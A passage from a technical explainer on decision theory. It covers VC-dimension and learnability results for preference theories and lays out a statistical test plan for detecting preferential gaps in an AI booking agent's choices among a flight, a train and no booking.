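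The total depends only on strict preferences, so it can be zero for an incomplete agent. It doesn't distinguish an agent with preferential gaps between all the options from one that is indifferent between them. The total measures how much completing a preference would change the agent's choices, which may be what a developer cares about, but a low total is not evidence that the agent satisfies the completeness axiom.

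### Recovering preferences from finite data

Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, about how many choices an observer needs to predict the rest. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, describe a theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension as the size of the largest questionnaire that could not refute the theory, whatever the answers. A theory with a low VC dimension is easy to falsify.

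The theory that preferences are complete and transitive has an infinite VC dimension. If no option appears in more than one question, a complete and transitive preference can fit any set of answers, because nothing links one choice to another. Almost surely, 299 pairs drawn uniformly from the triangle have no lottery in common, so if the tester records only one forced choice per pair, the agent passes whatever it chooses and the test has zero sensitivity. For the sampling bound to be useful, the test of each pair has to include something more, such as a "cannot compare" answer or a small improvement to one of the lotteries.

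Adding independence makes the theory much easier to falsify. Basu and Echenique study bets on events with unknown probabilities, assuming that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The VC dimension of expected utility is then the number of possible states of the world, so with ten states, every questionnaire of 11 questions has some answers that would refute the theory. The same guarantee takes more than 250 questions for ten states, and more than 180,000 for 20, under Choquet expected utility, a more flexible theory in which the weights of events need not add up like probabilities. Max–min expected utility, in which an agent judges each bet by the worst of several probability assignments, has an infinite VC dimension with three or more states.

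The same number determines whether an observer can learn a preference from choices. A theory is learnable if, given enough randomly drawn questions, the observer can almost always find a preference that predicts nearly all further choices drawn in the same way. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions the observer will tolerate and δ is the chance of doing worse. Expected utility is learnable and max–min expected utility with three or more states is not.

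None of these results tests completeness. Basu and Echenique's general definition of a theory allows incomplete preferences, but the models they analyse all include completeness among their axioms, and their data record only which option the subject took. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) assumes completeness even more directly, because its model generates each answer from the difference between two utilities plus noise. Accurate predictions from this model don't rule out gaps in the subject's preferences either.

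Chambers and colleagues want the estimated preference itself to approach the true one, not just to predict choices well. An earlier version of their paper, *Preference Identification* (2018), warns that a large finite data set may not give a close approximation even when infinitely many choices would identify the preference exactly. One reason is that indifference among all options is consistent with any choices. The later paper excludes total indifference by requiring a strict preference near every weak one, even in the limit.

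One method for noisy choices picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest answers. For expected utility over lotteries, there is a known sample size that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With three outcomes and an error rate that stays clearly below one half, halving the tolerated error in the utilities multiplies this sample size by 2^16, or 65,536. The sample size is an upper limit, and a tester may need far fewer questions, but it shows how much harder it can be to guarantee a precise preference than a bound on the share of gaps.

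The method assumes that the subject usually picks the preferred option and that the tester almost never draws a pair the subject is indifferent between. An agent that tosses a coin in its gaps doesn't meet these conditions. Any value for the train from 0.51 to 0.55 correctly predicts the agent's choices outside the gaps and about half of those inside, so no amount of data singles out one value. If a tester fitted the model to several large samples and the estimates kept scattering over the same interval, the tester would have a reason to look for gaps there.

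### A test plan for the booking agent

Suppose a travel company wants to know how common gaps are when its agent compares lotteries over a flight, a train and no booking. The tester fixes one version of the agent, with its instructions and tools, and one kind of trip, say domestic journeys for one adult. With probabilities in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, there are 501,501 lotteries and about 126 billion pairs.

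In two thirds of these pairs, one lottery has at least as high a chance of the flight as the other and no higher a chance of no booking. The company isn't worried about those pairs, so a program draws two lotteries uniformly at random, keeps them only if one has a higher chance of both the flight and no booking, and repeats until it has enough pairs. The tester stores the list before asking the first question. If an agent has two values for the train, the share of kept pairs in which it has gaps roughly equals the difference between the values. A share of 1% therefore corresponds to values such as 0.51 and 0.52.

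Before the test, the tester tries the whole procedure on agents built to have gaps of that width. Some choose at random between options in a gap, some say they can't compare the options, and some follow a fixed rule. Suppose the procedure finds 80 of 100 known gaps. The tester uses the lower confidence limit, 0.72, as the sensitivity, so the plan needs 415 pairs.

The tester asks each question in a new session and makes it look like an ordinary booking request. The agent may name either lottery, call them equally good or say that it cannot compare them. The tester uses five wordings and both orders, and asks each version twice, which makes 20 sessions per pair and 8,300 in all. A pair passes if the agent names the same lottery at least 18 times. An agent that follows a strict preference in 95% of sessions fails on about 7.5% of pairs, so the tester should expect around 30 false alarms. An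 agent that chooses by tossing a coin passes on about one pair in 2,500.

The tester retests every pair that fails, using new wordings. The tester makes two versions of one lottery, one better by a tenth of a percentage point and one worse by the same amount, and runs the small-improvement test on each, with 200 sessions per comparison and the checks for noise described earlier. If the agent's choice follows the change in both directions, the pair passes as an indifference or a very close preference. If the pattern of a gap appears and survives the checks, the tester records a gap. Any other result counts as unresolved.

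One recorded gap is enough to reject completeness if the agent's preferences are transitive. When bounding the share of pairs that are gaps, the tester counts unresolved pairs as gaps, so with 415 pairs, even one unresolved pair prevents the tester from claiming that the share is below 1%. A tester who expects an unresolved pair can draw about 660 pairs from the start, which allows for one. Adding pairs only after a failure would raise the chance of a false pass above 5%.

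If all 415 pairs pass, the company can publish this sentence, together with the sampling rule and the calibration results:

> Under the listed instructions, this version of the agent showed no preferential gap in 415 randomly drawn trade-offs between a flight, a train and no booking. If the test detects at least 72% of an agent's gaps, an agent with gaps in 1% or more of such trade-offs would have less than a 5% chance of passing.
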